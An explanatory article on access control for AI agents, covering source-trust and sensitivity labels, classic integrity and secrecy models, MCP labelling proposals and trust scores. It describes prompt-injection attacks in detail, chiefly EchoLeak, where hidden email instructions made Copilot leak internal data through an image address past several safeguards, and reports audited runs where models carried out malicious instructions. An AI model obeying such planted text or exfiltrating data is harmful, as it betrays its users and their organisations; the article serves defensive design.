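# Access control for AI agents based on source trust and data sensitivity

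## What an agent decides when it uses content, and the two ways it can go wrong

Access control is the branch of computer security that deals with who may read, change or send which information. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by calling tools such as search, email or file access. Agents make access control harder because they act on what they read. Their text comes from many sources, including the person who set the task, colleagues, company files, web pages and strangers who send email. Some of these sources are hostile, and some of the text would cause harm if it reached the wrong people.

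One way to manage this is to label each piece of content and have software outside the model check the labels before the agent acts. Each label records source trust and sensitivity. Source trust is how far one can rely on the supplier of the content not to misuse the agent. Sensitivity is how much harm would follow if the content reached someone not entitled to it. Security researchers call these integrity and confidentiality (or secrecy), and have had formal rules for both since the 1970s. A designer can combine the two into a single trust score and compare it with a threshold, or keep them separate and test each against its own limit. In both designs, the checking software, called the policy engine, allows the agent's next step, blocks it or asks a person.

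### One task, three decisions

Suppose a sales manager asks an agent to send a customer current prices and add a line on how they compare with the competition. The agent's model only produces text in response to the text it is given, called its context, so it cannot open a file or send an email by itself. At the start, the context holds the developer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and the manager's request. The model first outputs a tool call, which is a request to read, write, send or run something outside the model. In this case, it requests a search of the company's files for "price list". Ordinary software runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model then runs again on the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the reply has been sent.

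The file search returns the published price list and a draft of the company's unreleased earnings that mentions prices. A web search returns an anonymous page that compares vendors. A search of the inbox returns the customer's question and an unsolicited email from an unknown sender that lists customers' account details.

Using this material involves three separate decisions. The first is whether an item may enter the context, because any item in the context may affect every later output of the model. The second is whether the item may steer the agent, that is, influence which action it takes or the arguments of that action (the particulars of a tool call, such as the file or the recipient). For example, the price list should determine the figures in the reply, but the anonymous page should not influence who receives it. The third is whether the agent may release the item, by sending it or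 something derived from it to a recipient outside its present audience.

Steering and release can look alike when the agent quotes a source in an email. If the manager ordered the email and the agent copies in a sentence from the web page, the agent is releasing content from the page. The page steers the agent only if it affects whether the email is sent, who receives it, or what else it contains.

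*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, separates the decisions in much the same way. In its example, an assistant prepares a report from approved records and delivers it to a named recipient. The assistant needs separate permission to read a record, pass it to an outside processing service, share the draft with a second agent for review, and deliver the result. The survey also distinguishes informing a choice from authorising it. A trusted directory can supply the address of Alice, whom the user has approved as a recipient. If a retrieved document contains a request to send Bob a copy as well, that would be a new disclosure, and the document's presence in the context does not authorise it.

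### Hostile steering and unwanted release

An agent can go wrong by letting hostile content steer it. In prompt injection, the usual technique, an attacker hides instructions in content the agent reads, hoping to make it act on the attacker's behalf. The anonymous web page might contain an instruction, invisible to human visitors, for any AI system to recommend one vendor or forward the conversation elsewhere.

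*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that the attack works because a language model processes trusted instructions and untrusted data as one stream of tokens, with nothing at the source to keep them apart. Developers can put markers around outside text and train the model to ignore commands inside them, but persistent attackers have kept getting past these defenses. The paper conjectures, but does not prove, that they always will. The difficulty goes beyond poor training, because agents often need to follow instructions they find during a task, such as the documentation of a service they have just discovered. A blanket ban on new instructions would make them much less useful.

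The other harm is that the agent discloses sensitive content, which can happen without an attacker. While writing to the customer, the agent could include a margin figure from the earnings draft because it is relevant to the question. It could also leak information without copying any text. If the draft shows a price rise next quarter and the agent advises the customer to order soon, it has disclosed something derived from the draft.

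Purdue University's *Integrity*, a set of lecture notes on access control, points out that a program cannot leak a secret it has never read, yet it can introduce bad information without reading any. Keeping the earnings draft out of the context therefore fully protects it from this agent. No equivalent measure exists for trust. An agent that has read no hostile text can still write a wrong number into the price list, so the defence still relies partly on the agent itself.

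### EchoLeak

In practice, attackers often use hostile steering to make an agent release data. The clearest published case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work. When an employee asks Copilot something, it searches that employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and chat history, and puts what it finds into the context. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the finders' account.

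The attack began with an ordinary-looking email from outside the company. When the employee later asked Copilot about a subject the email appeared to cover, Copilot's search brought the email into the context alongside internal material. The email contained instructions, phrased as if for its human recipient, to take the most sensitive information in the context and put it into a web address. Copilot's answer included an image with that address. The chat window fetched the image automatically, which sent the information to the attacker's server without the employee clicking anything.

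The researchers bypassed all of Microsoft's safeguards, including a classifier for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers and a browser rule on where images could come from. Reddy and Gujral (2025) note in *EchoLeak* that Copilot could not send email on its own. The attack could still extract data because loading an image from an outside address can also send data to that address. A policy that restricts only tools explicitly named as sending tools would not have prevented this.

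Two of the three decisions failed here, and getting either right would have prevented the leak. The system could have kept the stranger's email from influencing the image's address, or it could have stopped anything derived from the internal material from going to an outside server, in which case the email could at worst have spoiled an answer. Ravia calls this pattern an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted input cause the model to draw on trusted data in its context without the user's explicit consent. He compares it to a program with few privileges getting a privileged program to fetch things for it.

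INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's vulnerability database, gives EchoLeak a critical severity score of 9.3. Researchers demonstrated the attack, and Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. Microsoft deployed a fix on its servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw based on the same idea, found in February 2024 and fixed that July, in which a phishing email led the assistant to search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. The earlier attack worked only if the user clicked, but EchoLeak needed no click, so even a careful employee had no chance to stop the leak.

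### Four items and a policy for them

The items from the sales manager's task make a small test case. Let T be source trust and S be sensitivity, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A T near 0 means the company cannot rely on the source at all, and an S near 1 means disclosing the content would do severe harm. The numbers are illustrative.

| Item | T | S | May it steer the agent? | May the agent release it? |
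|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, the published price list | 0.9 | 0.1 | Yes | Yes |
| E, the unreleased earnings draft | 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| W, the anonymous web page | 0.1 | 0.1 | No | Yes |
| M, the unsolicited email with account details | 0.1 | 0.9 | Only after review | Only after review |

The last two columns show the policy a sensible company would want. P is the easy case. E comes from the finance department, so the agent may use it for internal work such as planning next quarter's discounts, but neither its text nor hints drawn from it should reach a customer. W is already public, so repeating it discloses nothing, though the manager may well want to check its accuracy before quoting it.

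M combines both problems. Nobody knows who sent it or why, so it should not direct the agent's actions. But the account details in it may be genuine, perhaps stolen or misdirected, and leaking them from M would hurt the customers as much as leaking them from the company's own database. Sending M to the data-protection team might be reasonable, but a person should make that decision. An unknown sender can supply a secret, so an item's sensitivity cannot be inferred from its source. A single trust score has to produce the whole table from one number per item, whereas two labels can handle the steering and release columns separately.

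### Two rules from the 1970s

Researchers at MITRE, a non-profit contractor to the US government, worked on both problems when the military began to put users with different clearances on the same computer. Bell and LaPadula (1973) started with secrecy in *Secure Computer Systems*. They defined a compromise as unauthorised access to information, meaning access by someone who lacks the clearance or the need to know. Their first report covered access in general, and they added a separate rule for writing in later work.

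In the finished model every subject s (a running program acting for a user) and every object o (a file or other store) has a secrecy level, written here as sl. The Bell-LaPadula rules are:

- s may read o only if sl(o) ≤ sl(s).
- s may write to o only if sl(s) ≤ sl(o).

The read rule is the familiar clearance rule. The write rule prevents a malicious or faulty program that has read a secret file from copying it into a public one, whatever its user intended. Together, the two rules allow information to move only to places at least as secret as where it came from.

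Kenneth Biba turned this around for integrity in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). Subjects and objects get an integrity level, il, and the inequalities point the other way:

- s may read o only if il(s) ≤ il(o).
- s may write to o only if il(o) ≤ il(s).

A further rule lets a subject invoke another only if the other's integrity level is no higher than its own, so an untrusted program cannot invoke a trusted one. The read and write rules together guarantee that information never reaches an object with a higher integrity level than the object it came from. Suppose information travels from object o₁ through subject s₁ to object o₂. The write rule gives il(o₂) ≤ il(s₁) and the read rule gives il(s₁) ≤ il(o₁), so il(o₂) ≤ il(o₁). The same argument applies to each further step, so the guarantee holds for paths of any length.

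Biba proposed a second set of levels because a single security level cannot express both who may read information and who may change it. His example was a database of interstate transport routes, used by many unimportant programs but critical to military logistics in an emergency. Everyone should be able to read it, but almost no one should be able to change it. The same is true of the published price list P. However, he thought it impractical to rate a person's trustworthiness separately for disclosure and for sabotage, because "human behavior cannot be so neatly divided". His argument for two levels was therefore about information, and the people who handle it could still have similar ratings on both.

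Applied literally, the rules would stop the sales manager's agent from working. To read all four items, it needs a secrecy level of at least 0.9 and an integrity level of at most 0.1. It can then write only to places whose secrecy level is at least as high as its own and whose integrity level is no higher. The customer's inbox fails the secrecy test, so the agent could not send the reply. It could not correct a typo in the price list either.

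MITRE also described two looser versions of the integrity rules. Under the low-water mark policy, a program may read anything, but its integrity level drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read. Biba thought this worked badly in practice because one careless read could lock a program out of files it needed to change until it was restarted. The ring policy leaves reading unrestricted, keeps the limit on writing, and makes the program responsible for vetting what it reads. An agent that reads whatever its searches return and relies on the model to recognise bad instructions is roughly following the ring policy, and in EchoLeak that vetting failed.

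### Why ordinary permissions are not enough

Companies already control access with permissions, typically by attaching to each file a list of the users who may open or change it. An obvious step is to give the agent the permissions of the person it works for. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* reports that Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon's cloud division and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend this. They would filter search results by the user's permissions before anything reaches the context, so the agent can never retrieve a record the user could not open.

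This is good advice, but it would not have stopped EchoLeak. Copilot was working with the employee's own mail and with files the employee could open, so every check of the user's permissions would have passed.

A permission check decides only who may read a piece of content, not whether that content should steer the agent. The user may open both a stranger's email and a memo from the head of finance, for example. Permission systems could ignore the difference between the two when a person did the reading, because most people know that a request in a stranger's email is not an order from their employer, but a model receives both as text in the same context.

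File permissions also cannot control release, because a permission applies to a file and not to what someone makes from it. MITRE gives an example with two users and three files. User A may read file 1 and write to file 2, and user B may read file 2 and write to file 3. Although each access is legitimate, corrupt data from file 1 can end up in file 3, which A may not write to, and B can learn the contents of file 1 through file 2, even though B may not read file 1. An agent that reads the earnings draft and then writes an email moves information the same way, on its own and in a few seconds.

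*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this sort of access control a "gate", which allows or denies access at the point of entry but does not control where the information goes afterwards. The paper examines eleven real attacks on agents, including an exfiltration from Copilot, and classes them all as failures to control information flow. Eleven selected cases cannot show how common such failures are, but they include coding tools, chatbots and a browsing agent, so the problem is not limited to office assistants.

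Rittenhouse and Johnson offer an answer to EchoLeak in their guidance. They write that risk concentrates where one agent has access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, and they advise against giving any one component all three. A company should split the work this way where it can. The sales manager's request is awkward because one short email requires all three: company files for the prices, the open web for the comparison, and a reply to a customer. Removing any one of them means giving up part of the task, unless the system can treat the price list, the earnings draft and the web page differently from one another.

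## How content is labelled for source trust and sensitivity

To treat the price list, the earnings draft and the web page differently, the policy engine needs a label on each. Software stores the label alongside the text, where the supplier of the content cannot edit it. Including the sentence "verified by your IT department" in the anonymous web page therefore does not change the page's label.

### Labelling by channel

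The easiest thing to record about an item is the channel it arrived through, such as the user's typed request, a company tool, the open web or a message from another agent. The software that runs the tool calls can identify the channel without interpreting any text.

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *Memlineage*, apply this idea to an agent's memory, the store of notes and documents that it draws on in later sessions. Their system, MemLineage, sorts sources into three classes:

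| Class | What belongs to it | In the sales manager's task |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | The user's prompts, and memory entries that the software writes with the user's explicit authorisation | The manager's request |
| Semi-trusted | Results from sandboxed (isolated) or audited tools, and entries derived from them under a documented policy | The price list and the earnings draft, from the file search |
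| External | Fetched web pages, third-party document collections, messages from agents on systems the operator cannot vouch for, and anything reached through these | The anonymous web page |

The middle trust class exists because a legitimate tool can return hostile text. For example, a digital signature can prove that the company's inbox tool produced a result, but the result may contain an email from anyone.

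For each memory entry, MemLineage records who wrote it (the user, a named agent, a named tool or an outside source), which earlier entries it drew on, and fingerprints of the original data and of the context at the time of writing. It also records a trust level from 0 for trusted to 3 for external, with 1 and 2 for text that the model derived from other entries. A signature covers the whole record, so any later change to the writer or the trust level can be detected.

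Messages from other agents are easy to mislabel because they can arrive in the same form as the user's own. Before version 2026.2.13, the open-source agent OpenClaw stored messages passed between sessions under the role "user" with no record of their origin, according to a vulnerability entry by the security company Miggo. One session could therefore give another instructions that looked exactly like the user's.

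Labelling content by channel is too coarse for an inbox. The same search, through the same audited tool, returns both the customer's question and the unsolicited email with account details. The software has to identify who wrote each message to tell them apart.

### Labelling by author and by approval

GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, has this problem on a large scale because strangers can post on its public projects. GitHub (2025) added a "lockdown mode" to the software that connects agents to the site. This mode restricts content from untrusted contributors in public projects.

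The same software can also label what it returns. pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026), the public documentation of the labelling code, lists two trust values, "trusted" and "untrusted". The label depends on who could have written the content. Issues, the discussion threads where people report bugs, always count as untrusted because an attacker can write in them. According to the documentation, files in a private repository count as trusted because only collaborators can change them.

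An author label is only as reliable as the check on the author's identity. Anyone can put a false name on an email, and an attacker can send one from a stolen account. Trusted people also forward text that others wrote. If the head of finance forwards an unsolicited email to the sales manager, the message has a trusted author but contains a stranger's text.

A person can also read an item and raise its trust level, which security researchers call endorsement. The sales manager might read the vendor comparison, find it sound and allow the agent to rely on it. This works only if the agent uses the same text the person read. If the page hides instructions from human visitors, a manager who checks it in a browser could approve it without seeing everything the agent will read.

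*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026), a policy language for agents, addresses a similar problem by tying each approval to one exact tool call. If a reviewer approves sending a summary, the approval no longer applies once the agent edits the summary or generates an identical one again. Each approval also expires after one use. The software confirms that an approval exists, but it cannot assess whether the reviewer judged well.

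### Trust and truth

Content with a high trust label can still be wrong. The published price list could contain a typing error, and the anonymous page could be right about every vendor. Shivakumar and colleagues note that the trust flag in their labels records only that someone has declared the origin trusted. In their example, a policy allows only the company directory to supply Alice's email address. If an attacker has altered the directory, every check passes and the agent sends the report to the wrong address.

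Trust also depends on what the agent is deciding. The customer's email is a good source for which product the customer wants, but not for how large a discount to give. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, therefore label each piece of evidence separately for the choice of tool and for each argument. They point out that evidence can lack authority without being false or hostile. For instance, an old address in the agent's memory may have been correct when the agent stored it.

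### Why a writer may lower its own label but not raise it

If suppliers could set their own trust labels, honest and hostile strangers alike would claim the highest value, since they would lose nothing by doing so, and the policy engine could not use the label to tell them apart. A supplier's statement that its content deserves less trust is believable because the supplier gives up influence by making it. For example, a company tool can usefully report that one of its results includes text from the public, and an attacker who reports the same about its own text gains no control over the agent.

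Let t_w be the highest trust the company allows for writer w, and t_c the trust that w claims for a piece of content. The label should then be

min(t_w, t_c).

Biba's write rule has the same effect. For sensitivity the direction reverses, so the label should be max(s_w, s_c), where s_w is the lowest sensitivity the company accepts for material from writer w and s_c is the sensitivity that w claims. A writer can make its material more restricted than s_w but not less.

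This power must be limited to the writer's own content, or a stranger could lower the label on the price list and prevent the agent from quoting prices. The rule must also cover the agent, which writes much of what it later reads. If the agent could set labels freely, a successful prompt injection could make it mark the attacker's text as trusted. Agenra therefore forbids the agent to change the policy, register values or issue approvals.

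### What models do with a trust marker

A simpler design would put the trust label in the context and rely on the model to discount untrusted text. Liao and colleagues tested how well models do this in July 2026.

The researchers assembled 450 tasks in which an agent has to choose its next tool call. They wrote 250 themselves and adapted 100 from a collection of retail and airline service tasks and 100 from a collection of function-calling tasks. Each task has one correct action and eight pieces of evidence. For the main test, the researchers removed the misleading evidence and added one statement that either supported or contradicted the correct action. In one task, the correct action was to exchange an item, and the contradicting statement supported cancelling the order instead. Every statement appeared in two versions of the prompt, which differed only in whether a marker described the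 statement's source as trusted and current or as untrusted and external. A written policy set out which kinds of source had authority.

The researchers first measured how strongly each model favoured the correct tool or argument. Models produce text in small units called tokens. If the correct answer has m tokens and the model gives token t the probability q_t, the score is

v = Σ log(q_t / (1 − q_t)), summed over t = 1, …, m.

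The test covered four models with openly available weights: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B and Llama-3.3-70B. A contradiction from a trusted source lowered the score by 2.079 on average, and one from an untrusted source lowered it by 1.098. For an answer one token long, drops of that size would divide the odds of the correct answer by about 8 and about 3. Marking the source as untrusted therefore removed only about half of the contradiction's effect on the score.

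Supporting statements showed a different pattern. Those from trusted sources raised the score by 0.448, while those from untrusted sources barely changed it (−0.052). Untrusted sources therefore had considerable influence only when they disagreed with the other evidence, which is what an attacker's content has to do to change an agent's action.

The researchers then let the models choose actions, adding a fifth model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Switching only the marker changed the chosen tool or argument in 5.4% of cases with a contradicting statement and 1.7% of cases with a supporting one. Most of these changes were improvements. When the marker on a contradicting statement went from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of answers went from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong.

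The error rates show how much influence was left. The last column comes from a repeat of the test without the written policy.

| Model | No added statement | Untrusted contradiction, with policy | Untrusted contradiction, without policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.6% | 3.0% | 5.1% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | 1.0% | 2.7% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.0% | 6.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.1% | 7.4% | 13.7% |
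| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 20.5% | 28.1% | 27.2% |
| All five | 6.7% | 9.5% | 14.9% |

Four of the five models made more mistakes after reading a sentence described in the prompt as untrusted. Stating the policy helped a great deal with Mistral but not at all with DeepSeek. Larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

A correct answer can also hide an agent's dependence on unauthorised evidence. In one task, a passenger asks for two bags, but the agent's records contain an old preference for four. Qwen3-4B answered two when it had all the evidence, four when the researchers removed the passenger's request, and two again when they also removed the old preference. Across the models, 2.4% of comparisons followed this pattern, in which the answer was right with all the evidence, wrong when a valid item was removed, and right again when the unauthorised items were removed too.

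These percentages are weak evidence of how often agents go wrong in ordinary use, because the researchers filled the tasks with conflicting evidence. The models tested are also much weaker than the strongest systems of 2026, which may discount untrusted text more reliably. On the other hand, the added statements were plain sentences, whereas an attacker can try many wordings and keep the one that works best.

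Showing the labels to the model still seems worthwhile, since the written policy cut errors from untrusted contradictions by about a third. But the model cannot be the only check, because the text it is judging can influence its judgement. To be sure that the anonymous web page never determines the recipient of an email, the company has to enforce that rule in the policy engine, outside the model.

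### Levels, categories and reader lists

The simplest common form of sensitivity label is an ordered scale. Agenra has five levels (Public, Internal, Confidential, Restricted and TopSecret), and the policy engine compares an item's level with the limit for the destination. The number S in the sales manager's example is a finer scale of the same sort.

Levels record how much harm a leak would do but not who needs the information. The earnings draft and an employee's medical certificate might both be Restricted, but the finance department shouldn't read the certificate and the company doctor doesn't need the draft. To distinguish such cases, an Agenra label can include any number of categories, such as credentials (passwords and access keys) or health data. A rule about a category also covers its subcategories.

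Under the usual rule for combining the two, a recipient with clearance for level s′ and the set of categories C′ may receive an item with level s and categories C only if

s ≤ s′ and C ⊆ C′.

Under the second condition, the recipient needs clearance for every category on the item. Categories also allow flat prohibitions, such as a rule against emailing credentials at any level.

The third form is a list of permitted readers, such as {Alice, Bob, Charlie} in a Microsoft article on controlling information flow in agents. Before the agent sends an email, the policy engine checks that every recipient is on the list. Of the three forms, this comes closest to determining whether a particular person may see a particular item, which a level cannot do. Shivakumar and colleagues note that an agent can send a Public summary to the wrong person, so their policies specify the permitted recipient and the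 number of sends separately from the level.

Reader lists take more upkeep because people join and leave projects. GitHub's labelling code handles this by marking content from a private repository as restricted to the repository's collaborators. The agent's side then looks up who the current collaborators are.

A list taken from existing permissions records who can read an item rather than who should. The unsolicited email with account details is in the sales manager's inbox, so a list drawn from the mail system would include the manager and the unknown sender but leave out the customers whose details the email contains. A list also doesn't show how serious a leak would be, so a company that wants a person to review only the worst cases still needs sensitivity levels.

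### Who assigns sensitivity, and what mistakes cost

The owner of the content usually knows best how sensitive it is, but has to remember to label it. Netresearch's *ADR-144* (2026), a design record, describes an AI extension to the TYPO3 website system that lets an operator assign a data class to each stored text snippet and each "skill" (a reusable set of instructions) that the software puts into a prompt. The software uses the strictest of these classes to determine which AI providers may receive the prompt. If the operator has not classified a snippet, the software places no restriction on it.

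Netresearch chose this default because the snippets had been in use for months, and blocking them all would have broken working websites. It made the opposite choice for newly connected tool servers, which stay inactive until an operator classifies them. The classes describe sources and not their contents, a limitation stated in the design record. If an operator marks a snippet containing a password as public, the class check lets it through, and a separate screening program has to catch the password.

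This kind of screening program is a classifier that reads the content and estimates how sensitive it is. It can find a password in a file that everyone believed harmless. It does worse when sensitivity depends on facts outside the text, such as whether a table of revenue figures has been published yet.

Tools can also assign labels. GitHub's tool, for instance, bases them on the repository's visibility. This takes no effort from the owner and never misses an item, but it repeats any mistake in the existing permissions. For example, a secret key accidentally committed to a public repository gets the label "public".

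The two kinds of mistake have very different costs. If a label is too low, the agent may leak the item, and nobody can take back an email that a stranger has read. If it is too high, the agent refuses a legitimate request or interrupts someone to ask for permission. Suppose an item is sensitive with probability p, a leak would cost H and a needless block would cost B. Treating the item as sensitive costs less on average when

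p > B / (B + H).

If a leak is 99 times as bad as a needless block, the software should protect anything with more than a 1% chance of being sensitive. That will include many harmless items. This threshold works only if people tolerate the blocks, because the label no longer protects anything if they approve every request without reading it.

Similarly, labelling a source as too trustworthy lets an attacker steer the agent, while labelling it as not trustworthy enough makes the agent ignore material it needs.

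Even careful people disagree about labels. Liao and colleagues asked three outside PhD-level annotators to relabel 300 of their test cases using a written guide, marking each piece of evidence as valid, invalid, neutral or outside the scope of the test. They agreed on the exact label about 67% of the time, and on whether a piece was invalid about 85% of the time. The annotators were judging authority, not sensitivity, but a company that asks its staff to label thousands of documents should expect some inconsistency.

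### When harmless items add up

Labelling each item separately misses harm that comes from combining items. Suppose a company has a staff directory with job titles and a table of the salary for each title. Both might reasonably be labelled Internal. But if only one person is head of logistics, anyone with both documents can work out that person's salary, which should be Confidential.

In symbols, the sensitivity S of two items together can be greater than that of either one:

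S(A and B) > max(S(A), S(B)).

Agenra, like many systems, labels combined material with the highest sensitivity level among its inputs. Material combined from Internal files would therefore still be Internal, even if the combination is more sensitive than any single file. Agents make this problem worse because they can search all of a company's files and combine the results in seconds, while an employee would need time and a reason to do so.

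Owners can write rules for the combinations of documents they know about, but 1,000 documents form 499,500 pairs, not counting larger groups. Checking the outgoing message as well as its sources can help, because a sentence that states a named person's salary is recognisable as pay data even if neither source was recognisable as pay data on its own.

### SEP-1913: a proposed standard for labels

When an agent uses tools from several suppliers, the labels need a common format. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard for messages between agents and the servers that offer them tools. Metere (2026) observes in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* that MCP standardises the messages but not trust. The host, the application that runs the agent, reads each server's own description of its tools and starts calling them. The protocol does not specify which servers the host may use or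 how sensitive the data used with them may be.

Since March 2025, a server has been able to attach four hints to each tool that indicate whether the tool only reads data, whether it can destroy data, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. If a server gives no hints, the host should assume the riskier answer to each. The hints describe the tool as a whole, so they cannot distinguish the price list from the earnings draft when one file search returns both.

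SEP-1913, a Specification Enhancement Proposal by Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, would add labels to the content itself. Morrow listed the fields in a message of 27 November 2025, which appears on the discussion page for Model Context Protocol's *SEP-1862*, a related proposal:

- `sensitiveHint` grades the sensitivity of a result as low, medium or high.
- `privateHint` marks private data.
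- `openWorldHint` marks content from the outside world.
- `maliciousActivityHint` warns of a possible attack.
- `attribution` records where the content came from.

The agent's requests can also have annotations, which show a server what kind of material the agent has been handling. Each item in a list of search results can have its own annotation.

The labels persist as the agent works. Model Context Protocol (2026), in a preview of a blog post on tool annotations, summarises the rules. Sensitivity can rise during a session and never falls, a yes-or-no hint stays on once any result has set it, and the list of sources keeps growing. If result k has sensitivity r_k, hint h_k and sources a_k, then the session's values after that result are

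s_k = max(s_{k−1}, r_k), b_k = b_{k−1} or h_k, A_k = A_{k−1} ∪ a_k.

In the sales manager's task, the file search would add the earnings draft to the context and mark the session as high sensitivity and private. The web search would then switch on `openWorldHint`. A host with a rule against sending private data outside would block the email to the customer, even if the email quoted only the published prices. With labels on individual search results, the host could avoid this by removing the earnings draft before it enters the context.

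MCP will not keep these running values. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026) removed sessions from the protocol, and the project has adopted that change as final, so the host would have to keep the record for each conversation.

The main objection is that a dishonest server can attach any label it likes. This was first raised about the 2025 hints, when Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the creators of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), asked "how a client makes use of this flag knowing that it's not trustable", according to MCP's official post of March 2026. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. As a compromise, the project decided to treat every annotation as a hint. Clients must distrust it unless it comes from a server they trust, and each client decides how much weight to give it.

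The post responds that a company running its own servers has good reason to believe their labels. It adds that a policy engine can compare the hints with other signals, so an occasional false hint need not decide the outcome. For anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot send data out, it recommends network controls or a sandbox, because a hint cannot provide that guarantee.

These replies are more convincing for warnings than for reassurances. A host can safely act on a warning from any server, since a false one can at most block a task. It should accept a claim that content is harmless only from a server it already trusts, following the rule that a writer may lower its trust but not raise it. However, because a session's sensitivity never falls, one hostile server could mark a trivial result as highly sensitive and stop the agent from sending anything for the rest of the conversation.

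The post also proposes a test for new annotations, which SEP-1913 may have trouble passing. Under this test, an annotation that is useful only when it is true is really a contract, and it belongs in a part of the system that can enforce it. A policy engine relies on such an annotation when it releases a document because a server called it public. Metere's proposal would help with part of this by having hosts admit servers on the basis of an attestation, a verifiable statement about the server, but an attested mail server would still deliver hostile email.

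As of October 2026, SEP-1913 is not among the accepted or final proposals in Model Context Protocol's official index. The protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a group in April 2026 to study this and similar proposals, lists it as a draft, meaning that it has a sponsor and is under informal review. It would still need formal review by the core maintainers, acceptance, a finished reference implementation and possibly a conformance test. The group, which Morrow and Reichel lead, can only make recommendations, and it has not yet settled whether the protocol should have annotations on tool results at all. GitHub published the label definitions for its own server in May 2026, before that question was settled, and left enforcement to a separate service.

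## How a single trust score decides access, and where it fails

Once content has labels, the policy engine still needs a rule for turning them into decisions. With a single trust score, the engine permits a use of item x when the item's score, f(x), reaches the threshold θ for that use:

f(x) ≥ θ.

The published scores described below rate tools or whole agents rather than pieces of text. A score for text would use the same arithmetic, so it would have the same strengths and weaknesses.

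### Adding up the evidence

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, presents a score for agent skills, which here means third-party extensions that let an agent search the web, query a database and so on. The accompanying tool, SkillFortify, rates each skill from 0 to 1 on four signals:

| Signal | Weight | A skill gets 0 if | A skill gets 1 if |
|---|---|---|---|
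| Provenance (p) | 0.3 | Its author is anonymous and has not signed it | A verified organisation signed it and others can reproduce the build |
| Behaviour (b) | 0.3 | Analysis of the code finds a critical violation of its declared permissions | The analysis finds nothing |
| Community (c) | 0.2 | It is new and has no users | It is mature and widely used, with no reported issues |
| History (h) | 0.2 | It has a record of security incidents | Its record is clean |

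The score is the weighted sum

0.3p + 0.3b + 0.2c + 0.2h.

The weights add up to 1, so the score also lies between 0 and 1. Bhardwaj divides this range at 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 into four levels: "unsigned", "signed", "community verified" and "formally verified". A company could require at least "community verified" for every skill it uses in production.

Many skills rely on other skills, so SkillFortify multiplies a skill's score by the lowest score among everything it depends on, directly or indirectly. A skill scored 0.9 that depends on one scored 0.5 ends up at 0.45. SkillFortify also multiplies the score by e^(−0.01t) after t days without an update, which halves it about every 69 days.

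Bhardwaj proves that better evidence never lowers the score. The weights are not negative, so if no signal gets worse, no term in the sum shrinks. Multiplying the sum by the lowest dependency score preserves the order. An author therefore never loses points by signing a skill or fixing a flaw.

A summed score is weak because good marks in one place make up for bad marks in another. Suppose a well-known organisation signs a popular skill with a clean record, and the analysis then finds a critical violation in it. The skill still scores 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.7, which is comfortably "community verified". A new skill with an anonymous author and no users can reach the same level, scoring 0.5 if it passes the analysis and its lack of history counts as a clean record. SkillFortify reports violations separately, so someone who reads the whole report will find the critical violation, but a policy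 engine that checks only the score will miss it.

### Caps and floors

Designers usually respond by letting a severe failure override the sum. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) rates the record of an agent's work on a task from 0 to 100 in ten respects and combines the ratings into a weighted trust score. The two largest weights, 0.15 each, go to whether the user's instruction survived intact and whether the tools returned correct results. Planning, choice of tools, tool arguments and alignment (the quality of the model's safety reasoning) count for 0.10 each. Memory, faithfulness to tool results and security count for 0.08 each, and consistency of execution for 0.06.

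With these weights, an agent that failed completely on security but was perfect on everything else would score 92. AgentAudit therefore caps the composite score at 30 whenever security, faithfulness or consistency falls to 29.9 or below.

The cap makes the composite score jump when the security score reaches 30. If the other seven ratings are perfect, a security score of 29.9 gives a composite of 30, while a security score of 30 gives 94.4. Low scores on those other ratings don't trigger the cap, so an agent with an alignment score of zero could still reach a composite of 90.

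Nag and colleagues ran five models once on each of nine tasks. AgentAudit also sorts each run into a behavioural class, and it classed several high-scoring runs as "unsafe compliance", meaning the agent understood a malicious instruction and carried it out anyway. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91 in one such run, an email task with hidden instructions, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 81 in another, a banking task. On a trip-planning task, GPT-5 and Sarvam 105B both scored 91, but AgentAudit classed GPT-5's run as unsafe compliance and Sarvam's as safe and correct.

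Some of these classifications may be wrong, because the trip-planning task contained no attack and Claude Sonnet 5, one of the models under test, judged every run. Still, a company that accepted any run scoring above 90 would have accepted these runs without learning that the same audit had classified two of them as unsafe.

Amazon Web Services' *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* takes the override further. It scores an agent's last 50 actions on accuracy (25%), safety, consistency and compliance (20% each) and efficiency (15%). Agents scoring 40 or below can only read and list, while those scoring above 90 have full access. Based on the weighted sum alone, an agent with no safety points and full marks elsewhere would score 80, enough for the second-highest tier, which allows agents to execute and modify.

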